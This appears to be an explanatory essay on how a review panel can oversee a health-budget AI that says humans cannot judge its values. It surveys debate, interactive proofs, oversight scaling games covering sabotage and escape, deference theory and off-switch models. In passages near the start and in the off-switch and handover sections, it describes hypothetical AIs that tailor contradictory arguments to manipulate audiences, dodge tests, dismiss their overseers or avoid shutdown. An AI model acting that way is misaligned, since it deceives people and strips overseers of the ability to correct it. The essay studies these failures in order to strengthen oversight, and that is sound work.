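Still, generalising from hard cases can be legitimate. If the reviewers had rejected 20 recommendations of many kinds, and later agreed they had been wrong each time, the AI could reasonably expect them to be wrong again. The panel could examine those 20 cases and decide whether the closure resembled them. But one epidemic model is very little evidence of how well the reviewers weigh lives.

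An AI's arguments may also change with its audience. It might tell the doctors on the panel that the patients are too emotional to judge its values, tell the patients that the doctors only want to protect their jobs, and tell the finance ministry that both groups are too slow to learn. An AI that will use any argument that gets its recommendations accepted is likely to behave like this, while one with a good reason for its claim is more likely to give everyone the same reason.

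Good teachers also adapt what they say. A doctor describes a tumour differently to a child and to a colleague, and both descriptions can be true. The panel can collect what the AI has told each group and let every group read all of it. Different wording is harmless if the accounts are consistent, but contradictions are a bad sign, and so is any attempt by the AI to prevent the comparison. Because language models can react to small changes in a prompt, the panel should ask each question several times before giving much weight to a difference.

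### Several signs together

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of several warning signs overstates the evidence when the signs are not independent. An AI that wants less checking will probably refuse tests as well, so a panel that has already heard a demand for less checking learns little from a refusal of all tests. If each sign had a ratio of 3 and the two were independent, the combined ratio would be 9, which would raise the probability of bad values from 10 to 50 percent. The probability would rise only to 25 percent if the panel learned nothing from the refusal.

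The AI may also show these signs without planning to deceive anyone. Boudry thinks people often protect their beliefs in these ways without much conscious thought, and a model could pick up the same habits from their writing. The more often good systems show the signs by accident, the closer the ratios will be to 1.

Training an AI not to show these warning signs would make them less useful. If a developer penalised every mention of human limits, its model would stop making the claim whatever its values were, so its silence would not be evidence that its values were good. The training would also stop a system from making the claim when it was true. It would be better to let the AI make the claim and explain it, and to check its work in ways that do not depend on what it says about its reviewers.

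## How a weaker judge can check a stronger system

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, so people can check work that they could never have done. Even someone who couldn't solve a sudoku can check a finished one. Mathematics offers a more impressive example. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published on 26 October 2026, announced a proof by one of the company's AI models of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. According to a Chinese news report, *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), OpenAI obtained the proof on 18 October and finished putting it into the proof-checking language Lean the next day. Lean's checking program, which could never have found the proof itself, accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

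Putting a proof into Lean takes far less time than it used to. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, gives the example of a project that the mathematician Peter Scholze suggested in December 2020 and a large team completed in July 2022. Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, describes putting a 145-page research paper into Lean in about 36 hours. The extra step is worth taking. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists many manuscripts by an unreleased OpenAI model, some without Lean versions, and repeats the company's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

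As Lee explains, a proof assistant such as Lean checks that a formal statement follows from the axioms and assumptions used in its proof. A person still has to read the statement and decide whether it means what the mathematicians intended, but this is much less work than following the proof.

Values can't be checked in the same way, because the panel has neither a precise statement of what it means for the closure of the rare-disease programme to be right nor moral axioms that everyone accepts. If one axiom were that a year of life counts the same whoever lives it, Lean might confirm that the closure follows from this axiom and the AI's figures, but the patients would dispute the axiom.

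### Interactive proofs

Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied how a weak verifier can question a powerful prover that may be lying. In an *interactive proof*, the verifier asks questions that the prover cannot predict, so a prover defending a false claim will probably get one wrong.

Suppose a colour-blind woman has two balls that look identical to her, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. She holds them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, her friend can answer correctly every time. If they don't, the friend can only guess, and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right ten times in a row. After ten correct answers, she can be almost certain that the colours differ, even though she can't see the difference herself.

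The panel could use a similar test if the budget AI said that two groups of patients differed in a way no doctor could detect. The panel could remove the group labels from the records, shuffle them and ask fresh copies of the AI to sort them back into the two groups. If the copies repeatedly sorted them correctly, the panel would know that the records contained a real difference, but it would not know whether that difference should affect who gets treatment.

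In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) worked out what a person can conclude from questioning a language model in this way. In their main example, an AI proposes a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. This claim breaks down into *J* requirements, for example that a speaker's two sessions do not overlap. The organiser lists these requirements before questioning the AI, so the AI's answers cannot change what needs checking. In each round, the organiser picks one requirement at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records.

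A schedule with a conflict breaks at least one requirement, so it fails each check with a probability of at least 1/*J*, whatever the AI says. If the organiser makes no mistakes, the chance that a bad schedule passes *n* checks is at most

(1 − 1/*J*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With ten requirements, the risk of accepting a bad schedule after *n* checks is 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>. This is about 5.2 percent after 28 checks and 4.7 percent after 29, so the organiser needs 29 passed checks to keep it below 5 percent.

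With a list of ten, the organiser would do better to check every requirement once. Random checks are a poor way to find a single conflict, because on a long list they take about three checks per requirement. They save work when a claim can be false only if many requirements fail. If a false claim means that at least a tenth fail, 29 checks are enough for a list of any length.

People make mistakes when they check things, and the AI may answer a fair question badly even when its claim is true. Zhang and colleagues allow for both. If *q* is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, and *c* is the lowest chance that the person does so, then a false claim passes the check with a probability of at most

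*q̄* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

The evidence starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/*q̄*. The organiser accepts the schedule once the evidence reaches 20, and rejects it if a check fails or time runs out. A threshold of 20, or 1/0.05, keeps the risk of accepting a bad schedule at or below 5 percent, even if the AI adapts its answers to everything that has happened so far.

The organiser could also reject a good schedule. Each further check gives the AI another chance to answer badly and the organiser another chance to make a mistake, so the guaranteed minimum chance of accepting a true claim is the product of the chances that each round goes well. The table applies these rules to the list of ten requirements, assuming the AI always answers adequately.

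| Chance that the organiser carries out a check correctly | Passed checks needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a good schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 29 | 100% |
| 99% | 29 | 75% |
| 90% | 32 | 3% |

The last column shows minimums, and the real chance may be much higher because a careless organiser will often pass a good schedule. But the table shows why the checks must be easy as well as informative. An organiser who gets one comparison in ten wrong can still guard against bad schedules, but has almost no guarantee of accepting a good one.

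The organiser may also want to follow up on answers that look suspicious. Zhang and colleagues show that this is safe as long as some questions remain random. If a coin toss decides whether each question is a random check or a follow-up, the organiser needs 59 passes instead of 29, because the guarantee counts only the random checks.

In the paper's own tests, one language model questioned another about difficult exam questions, and no people took part. Answers that the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. So the mathematics shows what follows if people check reliably, but nobody has yet measured how reliably they would.

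The method also requires a claim that is definitely true or false, such as "This schedule has no conflicts" or "These patient numbers match the hospital's records". Philosophers disagree about whether "Closing the programme is right" is such a claim. Even if it is, the panel would need a check with a known chance of catching a wrong closure. Without one, the panel could not tell how strongly a pass supports the closure, and no number of passes would justify accepting it.

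### Debate and consultancy

Many claims in a budget don't break down into simple comparisons. For example, the AI's forecast of how many cancers a screening service will find may depend on conflicting studies that the reviewers cannot assess. In *debate*, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI. In *consultancy*, a single AI argues for one side, often while the judge questions it. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 because they thought that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie.

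Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this on 507 people in five experiments, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. About half the participants began with a false general belief about the topic, for instance that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read an exchange involving Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

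People who read a debate improved from 41.3 to 57.6 percent correct, a statistically significant change. These percentages fit a group of 92 people, with 38 right before the debate and 53 afterwards. Consultancy made no significant difference, with accuracy going from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. However, the two groups' final scores were only about nine points apart, which could easily be chance in groups of this size. The debate group's final accuracy was also not much better than the 50 percent expected from a coin toss.

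Groups did better. When the researchers combined several people's answers and gave confident people more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it, again a significant change. Discussing the debate with other people did not improve accuracy further, so a panel might do well to have its members read the arguments and vote separately. The researchers also asked some participants about a related question that the debate had not covered. Their accuracy after the debate was 58.4 percent, up from 50.6 percent before it, but not significantly better than chance.

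Most of the AI judges did not benefit from debate. In the tests without planted beliefs, debate significantly improved only GPT-5.2, from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's drop from 85.3 to 79.0 percent was not significant, but the small model Gemma-3-4B fell significantly, from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. When the researchers planted beliefs by instructing models to hold them, debate significantly helped two models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Panels of three copies of one model also tended to conform, and an outnumbered copy gave way more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Adding copies of an AI to the panel would therefore be a poor safeguard.

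Carro and colleagues think debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. This fits earlier experiments, in which debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, but brought no consistent benefit when the judge had all the information. So a debate may help reviewers more if they don't know the studies on screening than if they know the facts and have to weigh them.

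### When a critic helps

Developers can also use AI judges' verdicts as reward labels, the scores that guide reinforcement learning. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. A strong model solved each problem and defended its answer, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right.

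The critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with consultancy in three of the five pairings of models. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, and the judge improved mostly by accepting fewer wrong ones. In the other two pairings, the differences of +1.4 and −0.2 points were not significant.

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge checked less than it had without a critic, treating the criticism as testimony to summarise. Because they had only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis. They did not test whether it holds where a computer cannot verify the answer.

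Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. The panel could therefore start with one independent critique of the closure and spend its time checking the points it makes, which would take less work than a full debate.

### Letting the advisers settle it

The AI systems can also try to resolve their disagreement before the judge decides. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) told two AI consultants to look for the source of their disagreement and to change their minds if the other was right. They used 620 cases from expert-level exams in which one consultant was right and the other wrong. Weak AI judges averaged 62.1 percent correct with this method and 49.2 percent with debate. The method did better than debate in 10 of 12 comparisons, and the advantage was significant in 8.

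The method helped the weakest judges most, while stronger judges did slightly better with debate. But the judges had little to decide, because the consultants nearly always reached agreement, and the judge whose verdicts the researchers counted adopted the agreed answer at least 99.5 percent of the time. Before any discussion, the better consultant in each pair was right in 64.6 percent of cases on average, so a judge who knew which consultant was better could have beaten 62.1 percent by always choosing that consultant's initial answer.

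This is useful if the consultants are honest, as Jiang and colleagues assume. It would not protect the panel from a dishonest budget AI that persuaded a second AI to agree with it. Even honest consultants can fall into what the researchers call an "agreement trap", where both settle on the wrong answer. The panel should therefore ask what evidence led the second AI to change its answer, and check that evidence itself.

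### Judges who trust the system too much

A judge who knows that an AI is usually right may stop looking for its mistakes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. The AI helping them was right on three questions in four. Talking to it raised their accuracy to 71 percent, significantly below the 75 percent they could have reached by always accepting its answer.

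Half the participants first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. This did not improve their accuracy overall, but they did better on the questions that the AI got wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it is weaker evidence, but the panel still has a reason to ask for the arguments both for and against the closure.

In a second study, 106 people answered 48 questions each and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Those who also received the AI's suggestions for checking its answer were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for the others, which was not a significant difference. After their research, people in both groups were more confident in the AI's answers, even the wrong ones, so a panel may feel surer after a week of reading without having found out whether the AI is right.

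The first study sets a demanding standard, that any oversight method should do better than simply accepting what the AI says. Researchers can test this on exam questions because they know the answers.

### When the gap grows

Even methods that work today may fail against much more capable systems. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied this with four games between an AI overseer and an AI trying to defeat it. Depending on the game, the overseer had to find a hidden culprit in the party game Mafia, judge a debate, detect sabotage in computer code, or keep an AI from escaping in a simulated company.

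The researchers rated the models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent is expected to score about 1 point in 11 games. They then considered a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. The chain works only if every check succeeds, and three checks that each succeed 80 percent of the time would all succeed only 51 percent of the time.

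They used the results of the games to calculate how often the best possible chain would succeed if the last system's general ability were 400 points above the first overseer's. The success rate was 51.7 percent for debate, 13.5 percent for Mafia, 10.0 percent for sabotaged code and 9.4 percent for the simulated escape. The rates were lower still for stronger systems. Even the debate figure is not reassuring, since a judge who guessed between two answers would be right half the time.

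In debate, though, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters gained no clear advantage over the judge. With sabotaged code, greater ability helped the attacker more than the overseer. An overseer's chances therefore depend on the task it chooses as well as the size of the capability gap. But Engels and colleagues assumed that the debaters would oppose each other, and they warn that advanced systems might instead cooperate to deceive the judge. These were also simplified games between AI models, so the percentages are not forecasts for a hospital panel.

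### Splitting the recommendation into parts

The panel doesn't have to judge the closure as a whole. The AI's argument might be:

1. Each million pounds saves 50 years of life in the rare-disease programme and 60 in cancer screening.
2. The health service should save as many years of life as it can.
3. So it should close the programme and spend the money on screening.

The first line is a factual premise, the second is a value judgement, and the third is an inference from the other two. The panel can also ask whether the AI follows the second line consistently in other cases.

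| Part of the recommendation | How the panel can check it | What the check may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Factual premises | Random checks of records, an independent critic, later results | Facts that nobody recorded |
| Inferences | Recalculation, a proof checker, an independent critic | Premises that are false or incomplete |
| Consistency across cases | Random checks of past recommendations against the stated rule | A bad rule that the AI follows faithfully |
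| Remaining value judgement | Debate and discussion, without an answer key | Mistakes that the reviewers share |

Random checks work well for the records behind the figure of 50 years. Suppose the panel's statisticians find that the recommendation would change only if at least a tenth of the patient records were wrong. If 29 randomly chosen records were all correct, that would be strong evidence that fewer than a tenth are wrong, whether the hospital has 300 records or 300,000. But the checks would not reveal facts that nobody recorded, such as the emergency telephone advice that the patients knew about.

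The panel cannot check forecasts against records, so debate is most likely to be useful for them. The closest experiment, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), used 121 claims about COVID-19 and judges with strong and differing beliefs. Although the subject was controversial, the claims were factual, and experts had already checked them against scientific papers. The study is therefore good evidence about disputed forecasts but weak evidence about disputed values. Carro and colleagues report that their own human judges gained more from debate than the judges in this earlier study, though Carro's judges also started from a lower level.

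Inferences are the easiest part to check. The reviewers can redo the arithmetic, or have someone translate the argument into a language like Lean. The proof checker would reject the step from the first line to the third unless the argument also included the second. The AI would then have to state the value judgement openly, so it could not present the closure as a matter of arithmetic.

Whether the AI applies its values consistently is a factual question, so the panel can check it without judging whether those values are good. For example, the statement "Each of my last 400 recommendations saved as many years of life as the budget allowed" breaks down into 400 claims, one for each recommendation. To be sure there are no exceptions, the panel would have to check nearly all of them. But if the AI broke its rule in at least 5 percent of cases, 59 random checks would have a 95 percent chance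 of finding an exception. This method tests a rule the AI has stated in advance, so it complements the audits that outsiders can use to discover what an AI favours.

### The value judgement that is left

Once the panel has checked the other parts, it can often narrow the moral question. Suppose some reviewers think a year of life should count for more when a patient has no other treatment. On the AI's figures, they should keep the programme open if they count such a year as worth more than 60/50, or 1.2, times a year for other patients. They only have to agree on whether the weight is above 1.2, not on its exact value.

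The threshold depends on the forecast. If screening could save between 45 and 75 years of life per million pounds, the threshold is between 0.9 and 1.5. Reviewers who would double the value of a year for patients without alternatives can reject the closure anywhere in that range, but those who would multiply it by 1.3 need a more precise forecast to decide.

Debate could help the reviewers think about which weight is right. One AI might point out that a weight of 2 would also keep open a programme the panel was glad to close last year. As in Nguyen's *Challenger* case, the reviewers would judge such reasons for themselves. However, nobody can say how often such debates lead people to the right weight, because researchers have no known correct answers to compare the results with.

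The debaters may not be evenly matched either. In a 2025 study of subjective questions, Carro and colleagues found that AI debaters are more persuasive when they argue for what they already believe. If two copies of the budget AI debated the closure, the one defending the programme might lose because it argued against its own values. The panel could use systems from different developers and have each argue both sides. If the reviewers favoured one system whichever side it defended, they would know that its skill was influencing them more than the arguments.

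Splitting the question also has risks. Zhang and colleagues describe experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some bad arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. The choice of parts can also hide a value judgement. For example, an AI that reports only years of life leaves out pain, and checking its figures would not correct the omission. So at least one reviewer should read the whole argument, and the panel should write its own list of what matters before it sees the AI's.

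Zhang and colleagues cite formal work on debate that gives human judgement a different role. A long computation occasionally requires a person's judgement, and the person's answers define what is correct. A panel could use this method to check whether a very complex budget fits the judgements its members would make, and they would need to answer only a few small questions, such as which of two patients should come first. But the budget AI says those judgements are mistaken, and a method that treats them as correct by definition cannot show that the AI is wrong.

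## How far to defer while the question is open

The panel has to set a budget even though it can't yet tell whether the AI weighs lives better than its reviewers do. It must decide separately how far to believe the AI and how much power to give it. It could think the AI is probably right and still limit its power, just as a patient may think a surgeon is probably right and still want a second opinion before an amputation.

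### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Keren's *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* explains the philosopher Joseph Raz's test for when one person has authority over another. The test is whether people would do better, by the reasons they already have, if they followed the authority than if they tried to follow those reasons themselves. Linda Zagzebski applied this idea to belief. In her view, an authority's belief *preempts* other people's reasons, meaning that it replaces them instead of being weighed alongside them. A panel that treated the budget AI this way would stop considering whether to close the rare-disease programme as soon as the AI recommended closing it.

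The usual argument for preemption appeals to track records. Suppose the AI gets 90 of every 100 yes-or-no questions right, the panel gets 70 right, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 34 questions, and the AI will be right on 27 of those. If the panel always adopts the AI's answer, it gets 90 right. If it sides with the AI in a random half of the disagreements, it gets only 80 right.

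But the reviewers can pick questions where they have information the AI lacks, instead of choosing at random. If they overrule it on only five such questions and are right about four, they get 93 right overall. Overruling the AI improves the total if the reviewers are right in more than half of the cases they pick. They may not be, since the people whom Recchia and colleagues tested would have done better by always accepting the AI's answer. The panel should therefore record whether it was right to overrule the AI whenever the correct answer later becomes clear.

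On a *total evidence* view, an authority's verdict is a reason, often a very strong one, that people weigh together with their own reasons. *Epistemic Deference to AI*, by the philosopher Benjamin Lange, defends this view for AI systems. Suppose the reviewers think a year of life for patients with no other treatment is worth 1.3 ordinary years, while the AI counts it as 1. On the AI's figures, the programme should stay open if the right number is above 1.2. Under preemption, the reviewers would adopt the AI's number and close the programme. If they took a weighted average of the two numbers, they would close it only if they gave the AI's number more than a third of the weight.

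The track-record argument does not justify that much deference, because the AI has shown skill at forecasting but not at weighing lives. The panel could adopt the AI's estimate of how many cancers a screening service will find while giving much less weight to its view of their relative importance.

Lange thinks preemption is riskier with an AI than with a human expert. If a system is usually right but does not show its reasoning, its users may assume that it has already taken their own reasons into account. Keren, who defends preemption, says that trusting someone partly means having a reason not to take certain precautions. Parents who put hidden cameras all over the house, for example, do not trust their babysitter. This is a difficulty for overseers because their job consists largely of precautions, and a panel that trusted the AI in this sense would have stopped overseeing it.

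Keren also points out that experts can only pass on good reasons for belief that they already have. An expert can't create such a reason just by believing something, whereas a government can create a duty to drive on the left by ordering people to do so. If the AI has no good reason for its way of weighing lives, the panel will not acquire one by deferring to it.

### When to withhold deference

Lange thinks people should by default defer to an AI that has proven more reliable than they are. But he lists four grounds for withholding deference, and the panel can check each of them.

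One reason to defer less is that the question lies outside the field in which people have validated the AI. This clearly applies to the value judgement behind the closure, since nobody has validated any system's ability to weigh lives. It doesn't apply to the forecasts if the AI has a good record of forecasting similar programmes.

Evidence of systematic bias or repeated errors is another reason not to defer. Suppose the AI's own figures rate 30 programmes as equally cost-effective, but it recommends closing nine of the ten small ones and only four of the 20 large ones. Its stated rule would not explain this pattern, so the panel should not defer until the AI or its developer can explain it.

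The panel should also hold back from deferring if a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees. If a second system with an equally good forecasting record forecasts that screening will save far fewer people, the panel has no reason to prefer the first system's forecast. If the systems disagree about how to weigh lives, neither has been shown to be reliable on that question, and the disagreement is a reason to be less confident in both.

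Finally, the reviewers may have evidence that the AI has probably not considered, such as the emergency calls that other hospitals make to the programme's doctors. A defender of preemption could object that people nearly always think they know something the expert has overlooked. The panel can answer much of this objection by giving the AI the evidence and asking again. If the AI keeps its recommendation, it should be able to say why the evidence makes no difference.

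Outrage is not on this list, though some reviewers may find the closure so shocking that they conclude the AI can't be an expert. In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann accepts that an outrageous judgement seems to give laypeople a perfect reason to doubt a supposed expert, but argues that they should not use their own reasons about a subject against expert testimony. The panel can take a middle course and treat its shock as a reason to look harder for bias or missing evidence.

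The panel therefore has good reason not to defer on the value judgement, but perhaps no reason to reject the forecasts. It can decline to defer without concluding that the AI is wrong, but it still has to act.

### What a mistake would cost

If deferring gains *G* when the AI is right and loses *L* when it is wrong, the panel should expect to benefit only if the probability that the AI is right is above

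*L* / (*L* + *G*)

Suppose the panel is considering giving the AI permanent power to close programmes without review. The panel would gain 10 if this turned out well and lose 100 if it turned out badly, perhaps because specialist teams would break up and nobody could reassemble them. It would need to be more than 100/110, or 91 percent, sure that the decision would turn out well. If it instead ran a one-year trial, in which the AI controlled a small part of the budget and the panel could take back control at any time, it might stand to gain 4 or lose 5. It would then need to be more than 5/9, or 56 percent, sure.

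The panel may not need a precise probability, as these invented numbers show. When it started out 90 percent sure that this AI had good values, and knew only a little about how an AI with good values would behave, the probability of good values came out between 82 and 99 percent. If the panel uses that range as the chance that deferring would turn out well, the trial is worthwhile anywhere in the range, but permanent deference is worthwhile only in the upper half.

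The trial can also provide evidence. Suppose the panel is 80 percent sure the AI is good, a good AI would always pass the trial, and a bad one would pass 10 percent of the time. A pass then raises the panel's confidence to about 98 percent, which is enough for permanent deference on these numbers. But if a bad AI would recognise the trial and behave well until it ended, a pass would leave the panel only 80 percent sure.

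At 90 percent, the panel should refuse permanent deference, even though refusing will probably mean giving up a real benefit. A trial is only partly reversible, because the panel can end it and take back control of the money but can't undo any patient deaths caused by how the AI spent it.

### The off-switch game

The AI also has to decide when to defer. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this decision as a game between a robot and a human. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to approve it or switch the robot off. The robot wants whatever is good for the human but is unsure what that is. If the human always decides correctly, the robot never does worse by asking, because the human will stop harmful actions and allow the rest.

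People make mistakes, so suppose the human gives the wrong answer at a rate *e*. Suppose also that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise. If the robot acts alone, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2. Switching off is worth 0. If it asks, it gets the +10 only when the human correctly approves a good action and the −20 only when the human wrongly approves a bad one:

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e* = 6 − 14*e*

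This is better than switching off as long as *e* is below 43 percent. The table shows what happens when the robot is more confident.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting alone | Switching off | Asking | Asking is best if *e* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 − 14*e* | 43% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 − 10.5*e* | about 10% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | about 2% |

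In this game, "humans cannot judge" means that the reviewers' error rate is too high, and how high is too high depends on the AI's confidence. If the panel's reviewers are wrong 20 percent of the time, an AI that is 60 percent confident should ask them, while one that is 95 percent confident should act alone. An overconfident AI will therefore dismiss its overseers too soon. If it is 95 percent confident but should be only 60 percent confident, it will act alone with an expected payoff of −2, when asking the reviewers would have given it an expected payoff of 3.2.

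Even if the claim is true, the AI should not necessarily act alone. Reviewers who were no better than a coin toss would be wrong 50 percent of the time. For the AI that is 60 percent confident, asking them would be worth −1 and acting alone would be worth −2, so it should switch itself off. Acting alone is better than switching off only if the AI is more than two-thirds confident about the closure, and it would have to justify that confidence separately.

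The budget AI might compare the panel to a toddler, but the two cases differ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool. The car's task is clear, and the toddler could not understand what was wrong with its driving. The AI's task in the closure is not clear, because people disagree about how to weigh lives, and the reviewers can understand much of what is at stake.

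The reviewers may also make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by setting the chance that the human approves an action worth *U* at

1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/*β*))

where a larger *β* means a less reliable human. If *β* is 10, the human wrongly rejects the good action 27 percent of the time but wrongly approves the bad one only 12 percent of the time. Asking is then worth about 3.4 to the robot that is 60 percent confident. Real reviewers may not follow this pattern, especially if the worst harms are hard to see.

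### When the AI is wrong about what people want

The game assumes that the AI has an accurate picture of what it doesn't know. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that works out from the orders what the person wants and does that. If the second robot's model of human preferences is right, it does better on average than the first whenever the person makes mistakes. This result is an argument for letting a good AI disobey.

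But if the model leaves out something the person cares about, the robot obeys less than it should. Suppose the budget AI's model omits the idea that losing one's only treatment is especially bad. The AI will then treat objections based on that idea as mistakes, and the more often the reviewers raise them, the less competent the reviewers will seem. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should make robots err on the side of obedience while their models are imperfect.

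*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), a reply to the off-switch game, shows why an off switch should not depend on the AI's own estimates. In one example, an AI has a 10 percent chance of a programming error that reverses a sign in its values. Half of the time this error leads to a loss of 50, which lowers the expected result by 2.5, while the most that anyone can gain is 2. An off switch does not help if the AI decides whether to obey it, because the faulty AI has no incentive to. If its designers make it always obey a shutdown order, the human can expect a gain of 0.9. The problem returns if the faulty AI can avoid the situations in which the switch works.

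The panel's veto should therefore be built into the health service's payment system, so that money moves only after the panel approves, and should not rely on the AI's willingness to wait. Developers can also design the AI so that it never weighs shutdown against its task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes ranking safety goals strictly above the task, so that no gain on the task can outweigh them.

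### When the AI knows more

The original off-switch game also assumes that the human knows everything the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption, and its result is the best formal support for an AI that sometimes acts without asking.

In their example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and her AI assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is old or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

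| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she should say no on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and yes on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. Their expected payoff is then 1. It rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code. So the assistant does better by sometimes not asking, even though she reasons perfectly and they want the same thing.

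The budget AI could say that it is in the same position, since it knows things about the closure that the panel doesn't. But the example only works because the assistant doesn't tell her which code it has. Garber and colleagues prove that if the AI can communicate everything it has observed, the human can safely make every decision. Partial communication, however, can make the best AI defer less often. Their model also assumes that the AI and the human have the same goals, and the panel doesn't know whether that is true of the budget AI.

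### The argument for handing decisions over

Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, gives three reasons why humans should eventually let AIs make most important decisions. Developers can aim for virtue when they build an AI, whereas evolution shaped people without any such aim. AIs will also be more intelligent, and they will decide quickly enough to keep up with very fast technological change. Bentham's Bulldog favours AIs that revise their values in response to moral arguments, because locking in today's values might preserve terrible mistakes, as locking in the values of any past society would have.

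Bentham's Bulldog objects to the compromise of letting AIs give advice while people keep a veto, arguing that giving a beginner a veto over Magnus Carlsen's moves would not improve his chess. A veto might do the most harm where AI advice is most valuable, because people have already corrected many of the errors they were willing to correct, and those that remain are often ones they want to keep. For instance, most people would probably ignore an AI that concluded that the suffering of wild animals mattered enormously. A health panel might likewise reject every recommendation that favoured a group of patients it had always neglected.

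This is a serious objection to human control, and the panel should expect its veto to block some good decisions. But people know from Carlsen's results that he plays better than a beginner, and nobody doubts that he is trying to win. If he might have been bribed to lose, even a beginner's veto could be useful, because a beginner can see when he gives away his queen for nothing.

The essay also sets conditions that the budget AI does not meet. Before a handover, people should have strong evidence that the AIs are not secretly pursuing other aims. The AIs should have stable preferences, reason well about philosophy, and have proved themselves in less important decisions, such as running a company. An early handover should ideally be reversible. People could establish all this only if they could judge an AI's values and reasoning to some extent. So the argument for a handover works only if the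 AI's claim that humans cannot judge its values is at least partly false.

It may be hard to tell whether an AI reasons well about philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether they consider AIs better than the best human philosophers. Wei Dai, who has long written about philosophical problems in AI safety, notes that humans have a history of philosophical progress and wants some assurance that an AI is doing philosophy correctly rather than just optimising to persuade people. Dai fears that AIs will optimise for persuasion by default, in which case they could win over philosophers like everybody else. Human philosophers also have reasons to be persuasive, but they do not all learn from the same training process, so they are more likely to expose each other's tricks.

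People may also lose the ability to judge if they stop using it. Cosmos Institute's *The Artificial Spectator* draws on Adam Smith, who thought that people develop a conscience by imagining how an impartial observer would see their actions. Someone who asks a chatbot instead gets an answer without the practice. The essay offers no measurements. Lange similarly worries that doctors and other experts will lose their skills if they always defer to AI. In the off-switch game, deference would then gradually raise the human error rate *e*, so an AI that said too early that people could not judge might help make that true.

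### Evolution and human values

An AI could also argue that human values are unreliable because of where they came from. Dale and Saad (2024) explain such arguments in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. In *evolutionary debunking arguments*, natural selection is like the pill, because it favored values that helped people survive and reproduce, whether or not those values were true.

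Some of these arguments target particular values. For example, the AI might say that the reviewers care too much about the patients they have met because their ancestors lived in small groups and gained from helping those around them. If so, their sympathy is a weaker reason to keep the programme open. But it doesn't follow that they should close it, just as learning that a pill made someone believe baobabs are native to Australia doesn't show that the belief is false. The reviewers may also have reasons to keep it open that don't depend on having met any patients.

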